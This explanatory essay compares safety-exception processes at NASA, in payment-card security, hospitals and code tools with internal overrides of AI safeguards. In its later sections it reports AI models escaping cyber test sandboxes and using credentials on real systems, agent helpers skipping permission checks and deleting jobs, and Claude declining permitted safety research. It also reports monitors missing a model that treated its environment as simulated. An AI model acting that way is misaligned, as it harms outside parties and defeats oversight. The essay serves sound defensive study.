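The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the "normalization of deviance". In her account, engineers find that a part is not behaving as designed, study the damage and conclude that the design can tolerate it. When the same damage appears again, it looks like confirmation of their analysis instead of a warning. Slightly worse damage then becomes part of the "experience base", the record of what the shuttle has survived. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this record to an "elastic waistband". Each decision can seem reasonable because reviewers compare the new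 damage with the last damage they accepted, not with the original requirement.

Mulloy later said that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight" because NASA had accepted and expected it.

An engineer at an AI company would be reasoning the same way if they asked to switch off a misuse filter because it had been off for last month's test and nothing had happened. The earlier approval shows that someone accepted the risk, but it is little evidence of how large the risk is. A form could guard against this by requiring engineers to explain why the filter exists and why this test is safe without it, and by stating that earlier approvals don't count as a justification.

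The Board's support for Vaughan's account is not independent evidence. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says that she largely wrote the relevant chapter, and in *NASA Revisited* Vaughan describes working on the report. That chapter also says that NASA later lowered the booster joint's rating back to 1R. But according to the Marshall history, the joint kept its Criticality 1 rating, though some documents still listed it as 1R.

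A more serious criticism is that "normalization" implies everyone gradually stopped seeing the danger, but some engineers saw it throughout. In January 1978 two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, recommended redesigning the joint to prevent "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at Thiokol, warned his managers that the fault could kill a crew. Thiokol had assigned only five of its 2,500 engineers full time to the problem. It could earn up to 14% of its contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record. On this reading, managers with reasons to continue overruled engineers who had never accepted the damage as normal.

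The objection has merit for Challenger, although Vaughan's account allows for pressure from budgets and schedules, and even the critics at Marshall had not recommended grounding the shuttle. Her account fits Columbia's foam problem better, since the Board found no similar record of growing written concern before that launch. The two explanations call for different remedies. A new reviewer who goes back to the original requirement may correct a mistaken belief, but a reviewer facing managers determined to proceed needs the power to stop the launch.

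### Having to prove that a flight was unsafe

Under NASA's waiver system, people who wanted to depart from a safety requirement had to give reasons. But after NASA had accepted the fault for years, flying with it became the default in practice, and the people who wanted to stop had to justify themselves instead.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's Mulloy challenged their evidence, and Thiokol engineer Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Thiokol had little data on cold O-rings, partly because the problem had low priority. Tests requested in September 1985 had slipped to January 1986. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and promised to send new charts supporting the launch, so they wrote the justification after making the decision.

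While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of its damaged wing, and managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need". Without the pictures, the engineers couldn't show that the damage was dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that operations "must be proved safe, rather than the other way around", and concluded that NASA had inverted this burden of proof.

The safety staff who should have resisted were in a weak position because they depended on the shuttle programme for funding. One official also held overlapping jobs that required him to assess his own work. In the simple model, this weak position keeps the writer's loss (L) low, however carefully the safety staff read.

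### Who may grant a waiver

The Board recommended taking the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme. Warwick quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins." The Board wanted an independent engineering authority to set the technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

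The US Navy offered a model for handling waivers. In its submarine safety programme, managers need approval from separate technical and compliance bodies before they can adapt a requirement, and waivers are rare. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme also records the reasons for every technical requirement, so anyone who wants to relax a rule can find out what it was meant to prevent.

Before shuttles flew again in 2005, NASA gave its chief engineer authority over technical requirements and waivers. The chief engineer delegated that authority to senior engineers outside the programme's management. An AI company could similarly let someone outside the product team decide on overrides, and pay that person from a budget the product team doesn't control.

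The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the new waiver rules worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two shuttles in the first 113. At that rate, there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved. NASA also modified the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the waiver rules would be only part of the reason for any improvement.

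## Exceptions to computer security rules

Many of NASA's waivers went more than ten years without review. Computer security teams regularly get requests for waivers too, for example when a company can't install an update without breaking something it needs. They often grant an exception, which is a temporary, approved override. A thorough exception form requires, among other things, a reason, a substitute protection and an end date.

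### What a full request contains

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow the card industry's security standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025). A company that can't meet a requirement because of "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints" may use a compensating control, which is a substitute protection. The company explains the control on a worksheet at the back of the standard.

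The table shows how a shop might fill in such a form. In this invented example, the shop can't install a security update on its till server because the update would break the payment software. The first six fields come from the worksheet, as reproduced in WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*. Companies often add the last three to their own forms.

| Field | What the shop might write | What the field is meant to prevent |
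|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The supplier confirms that the update breaks the payment software | Exceptions for convenience |
| Objective of the rule | Stop attackers from using known flaws to take over the server | Requests that ignore why the rule exists |
| Added risk | Anyone who can reach the server could steal card numbers | One-sided requests |
| Compensating control | The server is on its own network and can contact only the card processor | A gap with nothing in its place |
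| Validation | A tester tried to reach the server from the office network and failed | Protections that exist only on paper |
| Maintenance | The network team repeats the test every month | Protections that lapse unnoticed |
| Owner | Head of store systems | Exceptions that nobody feels responsible for ending |
| Approver | Head of security | People approving their own requests |
| Expiry date | 30 September, when the new tills arrive | Exceptions that become permanent |

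The compensating control is the most important part of an exception request. Even if the rest of the form is boilerplate, the control keeps an attacker in the office network from reaching the server. Setting it up also takes work that can't be copied from an earlier request, so someone who wants an exception only to save an hour is unlikely to bother. A reviewer can test the control, which is easier than judging whether a written justification is sincere.

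The PCI Security Standards Council also tries to keep reviewers independent. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* says that assessors may not assess a control they helped to design or implement. Companies must document each instance of a control separately, which makes it harder to apply one approval to many systems.

According to Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS Compensating Controls vs the Customized Approach* (2026), an effective control may still cause problems at the assessment if the documents don't clearly show how it meets the objective. Relying on the documents is reasonable, since an outside assessor has little else to judge by at first, but it favours companies that are good at paperwork, as the US purchasing rule may have done.

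Most of the research on exceptions concerns systems in which users give a brief reason or none at all, such as those used by nurses and software developers. A nurse with an unconscious patient doesn't have time to fill in nine fields, and a developer is unwilling to do so just to save some code.

### Opening a patient's record in an emergency

Hospital record systems limit which patients' files each staff member can open. Because a refusal could be dangerous in an emergency, many systems let staff override the limit, which is known as "breaking the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. Nobody approves the access in advance, so deterring misuse depends on the review.

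*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on overrides of its access controls. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the logs for misuse was infeasible because they were so large and so many of the recorded reasons were predefined or uninformative.

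*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, gives figures from a Norwegian study that is probably the same one. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of users had done this. The share of all accesses that were overrides could be much lower, because a record counts even if only one person used the override once. Reviewing those 50,000 records for two minutes each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

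Most of these staff were probably not snooping. Patients move between wards and specialists, often unexpectedly, so a nurse with a good reason to read a file may not yet have access to it. The few people who look up a neighbour or a celebrity are hard to pick out among thousands of colleagues doing their jobs. A stock reason looks the same from either group, so q is close to zero in the simple model.

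Stricter requirements for reasons wouldn't solve this. The hospital would do better to widen staff's normal access rights until emergency access is rare enough for someone to read every entry. The minority of reasons that are informative can help with that, and Rostad and Edsberg used them to start working out how to reduce the need for overrides.

Software can also do some of the checking by comparing each access with appointments and ward lists, then passing only the unexplained accesses to a person. That would make snooping riskier, but the comparison relies on the hospital's other records and hardly needs the typed reason.

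### Passwords in shared code

Developers sometimes leave a password or access key in code that they share with colleagues, where anyone who can see the code can copy it. Some companies run a tool that blocks code containing what looks like a password. The tool makes mistakes, so these companies let developers bypass it.

*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) covers a year of data from one such tool at a large US software company. Developers bypassed 51.4% of the warnings, removed the suspected password in 26.2% of cases, and abandoned the change in 22.4%.

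Developers only had to add a special piece of text to bypass the tool, and didn't have to say why. So the study doesn't measure the effect of requiring a written justification, but it does show how a block performs without that requirement. Developers who made the safe choice and removed the suspected password tried to submit their code 6.6 times on average before the matter was settled, compared with 2.6 times for those who used a one-time bypass. Some extreme cases push these averages up, but the extra work seems to have fallen mainly on people who were trying to comply. Requiring a reason would make the bypass more work, though making passwords easier to remove might do as much good.

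The researchers also sent a survey to 451 developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 replied. They made the survey anonymous because people in a pilot had worried about being blamed. Half of the respondents said the tool was wrong, because the text wasn't a real password or because they hadn't introduced it. But 41 (36%) picked an answer that admitted the password was real, and 16 of them did not intend to remove it.

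Those 16 mostly thought the risk was low, for example because the password protected only a prototype. Rahman and colleagues think developers underestimate this risk, since an attacker can use an unimportant system to get into an important one. Nine others intended to remove the password later. Some of them didn't know what to use instead, and some said fixing it immediately would risk missing a deadline.

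If the replies are typical, developers deliberately left a real password in the code after about 7% of all warnings (14% of the 51.4% they bypassed), or roughly 10,000 warnings in a year. But three-quarters of the developers didn't reply, and those who had deliberately left a password in may have been less willing to answer. The company also ran later scans to catch passwords that got past the first check, which the researchers recommend to other companies.

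### Choosing a reason from a menu

The code-hosting service GitHub has a similar block, and it usually does require a reason to bypass it. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, developers choose one of three reasons, and their choice affects what happens next.

| Reason | What GitHub does |
|---|---|
| It's used in tests | Creates an alert that is already closed |
| It's a false positive | Creates an alert that is already closed |
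| I'll fix it later | Creates an open alert |

Developers get an open alert if they admit that the password is real and needs fixing, and a closed one if they pick either of the other reasons. "Used in tests" is the tempting answer for a developer in a hurry, but it covers both made-up passwords, which are harmless, and working passwords to test systems, which Rahman and colleagues warn about. Two of the 50 developers in their survey who said the password wasn't real went on to describe a working one for a test system.

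GitHub's design has several safeguards against false reasons. It emails the reason and a link to the password to administrators and security managers who follow the project, so they can check whether the reason is true. InfoQ's *GitHub Push Protection* (2023) quotes GitHub managers saying the tool blocks only types of password with a low rate of false alarms. Administrators should therefore be suspicious if many people choose "false positive". An organization could check a random sample of closed alerts each month to see how often the chosen reason was wrong.

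### Comments that silence a warning

Code checkers scan a program for likely mistakes and print warnings. A developer can silence a warning by adding a short comment to the code. This works like an exception with no expiry date, since the warning stays off until somebody removes the comment. The comments are public in open-source projects, so researchers can study thousands of them.

In *Quieting the Static* (2023), Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis examined samples of code-checker warnings that developers had silenced in Java projects, and inferred from the code the likely reason for each. Only 4% to 5% of the warnings were plain errors by the checker. Between 27% and 34% correctly identified problems that the developers had left unfixed. For most of the rest, the checker had correctly detected a pattern, but the code didn't need changing.

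Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, put the share of false alarms much higher, at 34%. They studied other languages and checkers, but much of the gap may come from definitions. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings based on a wrong assumption by the checker. Counting those as false alarms would raise that study's share to between 38% and 45%. Because research teams can define "false positive" so differently, it is a poor choice for a menu of reasons unless the form defines it.

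Hu and colleagues found that when developers silence a warning, the message accompanying the change often gives no reason. They examined 113 silenced warnings or groups of warnings in Python projects, reading the code and any linked discussion, and still couldn't explain 36 of them.

The researchers had more success with university students, whose course required them to justify each warning they left unfixed. The students left 274, and the researchers accepted the justification for 240. The students had a grade at stake and knew that someone would read what they wrote. The comparison is loose, since student projects are small and the tasks differed, but it suggests that people can explain these decisions when a reader expects them to.

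Some code checkers require a written explanation when programmers turn off a protection. The programming language Rust prevents many memory errors, but programmers can switch off some of its protections inside a block of code marked "unsafe". Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.UNDOCUMENTED_UNSAFE_BLOCKS* (2025) describes an optional check for a comment that begins with "SAFETY" and explains why the block is safe. The software can't evaluate the explanation, and the Rust Project's test file for this check lists a comment with nothing after "SAFETY" as valid.

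Even so, the check is useful for finding blocks that have no comment. Linux developer ojeda (2024) wrote that the project had long wanted to do this and to document the remaining cases. Human reviewers then have to decide whether the comments make sense.

A dedicated field for the reason can also lead people to write less than they otherwise would. In one Apache project, the justification field for silencing a warning contains only the word "compatibility", though an ordinary comment just above it explains that the project wants to support older versions of the programming language C#.

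### Exceptions that nobody ends

Hu and colleagues also followed ten Python projects over time. The number of silenced warnings generally grew, and some of the comments that silenced them had been in place for more than eight years. In the latest versions, 952 of 1,873 such comments (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. In many cases a developer had presumably fixed or rewritten the code and left the comment behind. About a tenth of the 952 had no effect because the checker's developers had renamed a warning and the projects still used the old name.

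Leftover comments can later hide new warnings. The researchers found 59 cases where this probably happened by accident. In one file, a comment at the top initially silenced three warnings and later hid 56 more about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person had added the comment and another wrote the code with the new warnings, so the second person may never have known about the exception.

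The same thing could happen with a misuse filter. If an engineer switches it off for a whole test environment and leaves it off, it will also be off for a colleague who runs a riskier test there a month later, even if that colleague never requested an exception. Limiting the exception to one test would avoid this.

Old exceptions can also weaken new safeguards. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found that one AI tool for finding security flaws flags a dangerous line of code but ignores the same line if it carries a comment that turns off warnings from an older checker. The tool's report doesn't mention the skipped line.

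Most of the comments that Hu and colleagues counted concerned minor matters such as naming conventions, and only about 0.5% of those in Python projects silenced a security warning. More is at stake when the US tax agency, the IRS, makes exceptions to its security rules. IRS officials can do so if they have a suitable justification and have assessed the risk. TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, found in *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage I.T. Security Risk-Based Decisions* (2014) that the agency did not document these decisions adequately and kept no central record of the risks it had accepted.

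Without recorded reasons or a central list, officials would struggle to find and end old exceptions. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended requiring complete information for every decision and training officials in what to record.

Setting deadlines didn't solve the problem either. US agencies must have a plan with target dates for fixing each known security weakness, which in effect allows the weakness to remain until then. Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses* (2023) reports that auditors found more than 500 plans at the IRS that had passed their target dates with the weaknesses still unfixed.

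Some departures from the rules never went through the exception process. TIGTA (2024) found old software on the IRS network with no recorded decision to accept the risk, even though the IRS had marked its plan to deal with the problem as complete. Accounting Today's *TIGTA* reports that the IRS ran reduced security scans for three years. Auditors asked the IRS to set up a formal process for recommending whether to approve such departures.

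### Why expiry helps, and how renewal fails

An exception with no end date continues until someone notices it and argues for ending it. Few people have a reason to do that, because the person who asked for the exception benefits from it and everyone else has other work. With an expiry date, whoever wants to keep the exception has to ask again.

This works best when the protection returns by itself. After a developer gives GitHub a reason, they can submit the password for only three hours before the block returns automatically, according to *Push protection*, a guide to the feature. Under the late IRS plans, by contrast, the weakness remained if nobody acted. The shop's exception would be hard to end automatically, because installing the update on 30 September would stop the tills if the new ones hadn't arrived. The shop would almost certainly renew the exception instead, so the security team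 should check on the order for new tills well before that date.

Renewals can make an expiry date almost meaningless. If reviewers approve a share r of renewals, and each request has the same chance, an exception lasts on average:

average life = length of one term ÷ (1 − r)

With one-year terms and 90% of renewals approved, the average exception lasts ten years. If reviewers approve only half, it lasts two. Three-month terms with 90% approval would cut the average to two and a half years, but people would have to submit and read four times as many requests a year for each exception. The extra work would encourage requesters to copy old justifications and reviewers to skim them.

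The easiest way to renew an exception is to copy last year's text. It takes a minute, and the reviewer has already accepted the wording, whereas new wording might prompt a question. The original owner may also have left, and the new one may know only what is on the old form. A year without an incident then looks like proof that the exception is safe, much as safe landings made foam strikes on the space shuttle look harmless to NASA.

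Renewal forms could make it harder to copy old answers by asking for facts that should have changed. The shop could give the date and result of its latest attempt to reach the server from the office network, the supplier's latest reply about the update, and what it has done since the last renewal to make the exception unnecessary. Software could then flag identical answers without understanding the text.

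Software can sometimes test directly whether an exception is still needed. The Python checker that Hu and colleagues studied can report comments that no longer silence any warnings, although this option is off by default. A proposed change to the Java compiler, discussed by Joelsson (2025) in *RFR*, would add a similar warning. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools also show silenced warnings again after a while, so that developers can reconsider them.

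An AI company could try something similar before renewing an exception to a misuse filter, by running the filter on saved outputs from the last test and counting how many it would have blocked. If it would have blocked none, the engineer probably doesn't need the exception. If it would have blocked many, the engineer has a specific reason to put on the form, and the reviewer has examples to check.

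## Safeguards switched off inside AI companies

Researchers could count silenced code warnings because the comments are public. AI companies don't appear to publish how often their staff run models without safeguards, what reasons they write or how many requests a reviewer refuses. Most of the evidence comes from incidents that companies disclosed, so it reveals little about overrides that caused no trouble. It is still detailed enough to consider whether having to write a reason would have helped in each incident.

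### Why staff run models without safeguards

An employee can work with weaker safeguards in several ways. With the classifiers switched off, the model may still refuse a request because of its safety training. A "helpful-only" version lacks that training too. The company also doesn't monitor some employees' work, so nobody checks afterwards what the model did.

The most familiar reason AI companies switch off safeguards internally is to test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses the results to design safeguards for the public version, and testing without filters is safe only if the test is properly contained.

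Safety research can also require switching safeguards off. Anthropic normally tries to remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. To find out what such tasks do to a model, its researchers trained one on 80 of them, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its test environment. In another experiment, which Zvi describes, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved known methods but would not invent new ones, and the researchers noticed only three days later. Researchers in that position have a good reason to want a version that refuses less.

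Companies also need conversations to train their models on. Contractors talk to a model and judge its answers, and some do red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful answers from it. If a filter blocked those answers, the contractors could not judge them.

### What companies say they require

The clearest published rule concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic (2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 on its policy page. Under those plans, staff would get access to the weights only after a check with a hardware security device, a justification and an employee's approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.

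That comes close to a full written justification requirement, with an approver and an end date. But an engineer can switch off a filter without touching the weights, and the plans don't set out what that engineer has to write.

It is also unclear how much of the plan took effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the company's latest risk report on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists two-party approval for access to model weights among ten controls but does not mention a written justification. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

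Other companies' public documents are no more specific. A June 2024 OpenAI post on securing its research systems describes requiring approval from several people, and setting time limits, for access to storage that holds model weights. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, includes a security level that, with some exceptions, prevents staff outside the core research team from accessing the weights on their own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published what an employee must write before running a model without its misuse filters. They may have strict internal rules and security reasons for keeping them private, but outsiders can't check.

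### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers described in the report.

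Because the internal-use flag had stopped the logging as well as the blocking, reviewers received nothing to look at.

Anthropic later had another of its models search every message people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk.

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
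| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on knowledge with harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it thinks an attacker would need weeks of help. Zvi doubts that argument in general, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems that a single conversation could solve.

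The review could also have missed real misuse. The report acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough, but staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming conversations. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

### Whether a written reason would have prevented the gap

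The Next Web doesn't say who applied the flag, whether anyone recorded a reason or how Anthropic discovered the problem. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider tipped the company off about a different failure on the same platforms. Staff may have found the flag while investigating that tip, but this is a guess.

The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. The filter may never have run on the contractors' traffic because that traffic already carried the flag. If so, no one switched off a working filter, and a form that appears when an employee turns one off would not have appeared.

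If someone had instead applied the flag knowingly and had to give a reason, they would probably have written "internal use", and a reviewer who pictured Anthropic's employees would have approved it. A box labelled "reason" probably would not have exposed the mistake, but a required list of who could reach the model through the exempted route might have.

Anthropic wrote at length about its risks in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, while the filter was off. The report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the people writing it didn't know about the loosening, so they couldn't take it into account. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

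Some checks can detect that a safeguard is off even if nobody knows it is. A company could regularly send a harmless test message that the filter should block, using every route to the model, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. It could also look for an unexpected lack of filter alerts. The later search flagged roughly 100 conversations a month, so weeks without an alert on a platform full of red-teamers should have suggested that something was broken.

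An expiry date on the flag would also have helped. Once the flag lapsed, the filter would have started running, and under a written justification requirement, anyone who wanted to turn it off would have had to explain why.

### Other safeguards that lapsed unnoticed

Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It disclosed several such issues in the same report, which Zvi and The Next Web describe.

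| Safeguard | What weakened it | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks on AI agents | Old instructions made an agent start helpers that skipped the checks | One helper deleted many jobs |
| Filters that keep certain experiments' transcripts out of training data | Wrong settings, for several model generations | An investigation of a recent model's behaviour |
| Keeping a model's private reasoning out of its training rewards | Faults in the training software | Further analysis, after staff thought they had fixed almost all of them |
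| Limits on who can use an unreleased model | Contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key | The outside tip |

In the first case, an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log or monitor this employee's AI use. The employee may not have known that the helpers would skip the checks, because the instruction to skip them dated from earlier work. Even if its original author had justified it in writing, the reason would have described a different situation, as with NASA's old waivers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

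Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on those computers, and the system includes simple ways to disable it, which the public version of the report doesn't describe. Zvi suggests that disabling it should at least set off a loud alarm. An alarm seems more useful here than requiring a written reason, because it would also go off when someone disables the monitoring by accident.

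### Cyber tests with the filters deliberately off

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and reported on 30 July that its models had got into real systems in three incidents. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

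The people involved knew that the cyber filters were off but did not know that the internet connection was open. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that it had gone unnoticed for about three months, and asked whether anyone had been responsible for reading the network logs (Casar, 2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

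The reason for switching off the filters was sound, and almost any reviewer would have accepted it. The compensating control was supposed to be isolation from the internet, but a connection was open. A validation field like the one on the payment-card worksheet could have revealed the connection if the person filling it in had tried to connect instead of copying the description of the environment.

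The missing filters mattered. Anthropic tested the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. Casar had objected to an earlier version of this claim because outsiders couldn't check it without the logs, which Anthropic was withholding. The company has since published the transcript of one incident, which allows a partial check.

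Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures. By September it put more of the blame on the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

### A reason that had gone out of date

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a related incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cyber challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm, and a person reviewing one agent's work rejected the most serious attempt.

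AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters for the same reason as Anthropic, and had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

A yearly renewal might not have fixed this, because a much more capable model can arrive within months. It would make more sense for approval to lapse whenever testers switch to a more capable model. The renewal form could then include a question about what the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

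The two overrides were also more dangerous together than separately. An unfiltered model in a sealed environment cannot reach outside targets, and a filtered model with internet access still has a barrier against carrying out cyberattacks. If different people approve the two requests, each may find the request reasonable and assume the other protection is still in place. An override form should list every other safeguard that will be off at the same time.

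The unauthorized activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI says dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have stopped the activity sooner.

### The new rules for tests

Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under new rules. The rules mostly require testers to check the conditions of a test, and don't demand a better reason for running it. Anthropic asks outside testers to:

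- block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model probe the environment for weaknesses first, under close supervision
- confirm that the task is solvable, since models that are stuck look for other routes
- tell the model which systems it may and may not touch
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It is also working on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls could address the kind of mistake behind the biological filter gap, because they don't rely on employees realizing they are making an exception.

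AISI came closer to adopting a justification requirement. Internet access used to be the default in its cyber tests, but testers must now "actively" justify it. AISI's post doesn't say whether they must do so in writing or who judges the reason. The change still matters, because the old arrangement, like NASA's, put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted more caution.

There is little evidence yet on how well the new measures work. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents it already knew about. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed one incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Known incidents are also easier to catch than new ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and records.

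Warnings also have to reach someone who will act. Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed in late May that the company's models were communicating without permission, but didn't escalate the matter. OpenAI disclosed the break-in about two months later.

### Unreviewed prompt changes at xAI

In 2025, people at Elon Musk's company xAI twice changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok without approval. These instructions, called a system prompt, accompany every conversation and shape how the model answers. The default safeguard was a colleague's review of each change before it reached users.

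In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and said whoever made it had got around the company's review process.

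A written justification requirement alone would probably not have stopped the February change. The employee had a reason and might have been willing to write it down. A second person might have seen how the instruction would look to users. In May, xAI already had a review process, which was evaded, and a written justification requirement could have been evaded too. The company needed software that blocks a change from going live until a reviewer has approved it.

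xAI promised something like this after the May incident. It said that it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

xAI did publish the prompts, and this soon proved useful. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, outsiders found a line in the published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed the line. But xAI said that an update to other code had brought back outdated instructions. Checking changes to the published prompt file would not have caught that update. It stayed live for about 16 hours, so the monitoring team doesn't seem to have been working well.

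xAI's explanation dealt with the technical cause, so outsiders still don't know whether anyone reviewed the July update. The company doesn't appear to have published evidence that the extra checks exist. It is also unclear who would be independent enough to refuse a change, since Musk has said, according to Zvi, that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety.

The company could settle part of the question by publishing a record of every instruction that reaches the live model, with the time of each change and confirmation that a second person approved it. Software would have to generate that record from the running system, because a separate file shows only the changes someone remembered to add.

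## Customers who apply for looser AI safeguards

When an outside customer asks for a weaker filter, an AI company has to assess who the customer is as well as their reason, whereas it already knows its own engineers. The best-documented requests come from security professionals, whose work testing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw looks much like exploiting it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work, and the programme gives vetted professionals less filtering. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, under the brand name Daybreak. Microsoft sells AI models through its Azure cloud service and lets customers apply to turn off content filters or change abuse monitoring (the automated and human checks for misuse).

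### What applicants have to supply

The table summarizes the current rules, mostly from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, and similar pages by OpenAI and Microsoft.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | What the team does and how it will use the model | Organizations describe their planned use; the published steps for individuals don't include this | Customers select a use and tick boxes |
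| Proof of identity | Photo ID, perhaps a live selfie; organizations add registration details | ID check; individuals also need a physical security key | Work email address and managed-customer status |
| Reviewer | Safeguards Team; the US government helps with the top tier | Team not named | "Gating Team" |
| Target time | Two days for the lowest tier, two weeks for the middle one, none for the top | None given | 5 to 10 business days |
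| Monitoring afterwards | Anthropic keeps the data and people review automatic flags, with some exemptions | Usage rules and some filters remain; data retention is a separate setting | Depends on whether the customer has also changed abuse monitoring |
| Expiry | None stated | None stated, but individuals can lose access if their account security lapses | None stated |

Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and Specialized Access is for those that test power grids and similar infrastructure.

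In the higher tiers, documents count for more than written explanations. A company's own red team has to prove that the company has a security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It also has to supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

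Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. This is a better question than "why do you want this?" because it makes them consider the safer option first. If the applicant already has Red Team Access, Anthropic could also compare the answer with its records of blocked requests.

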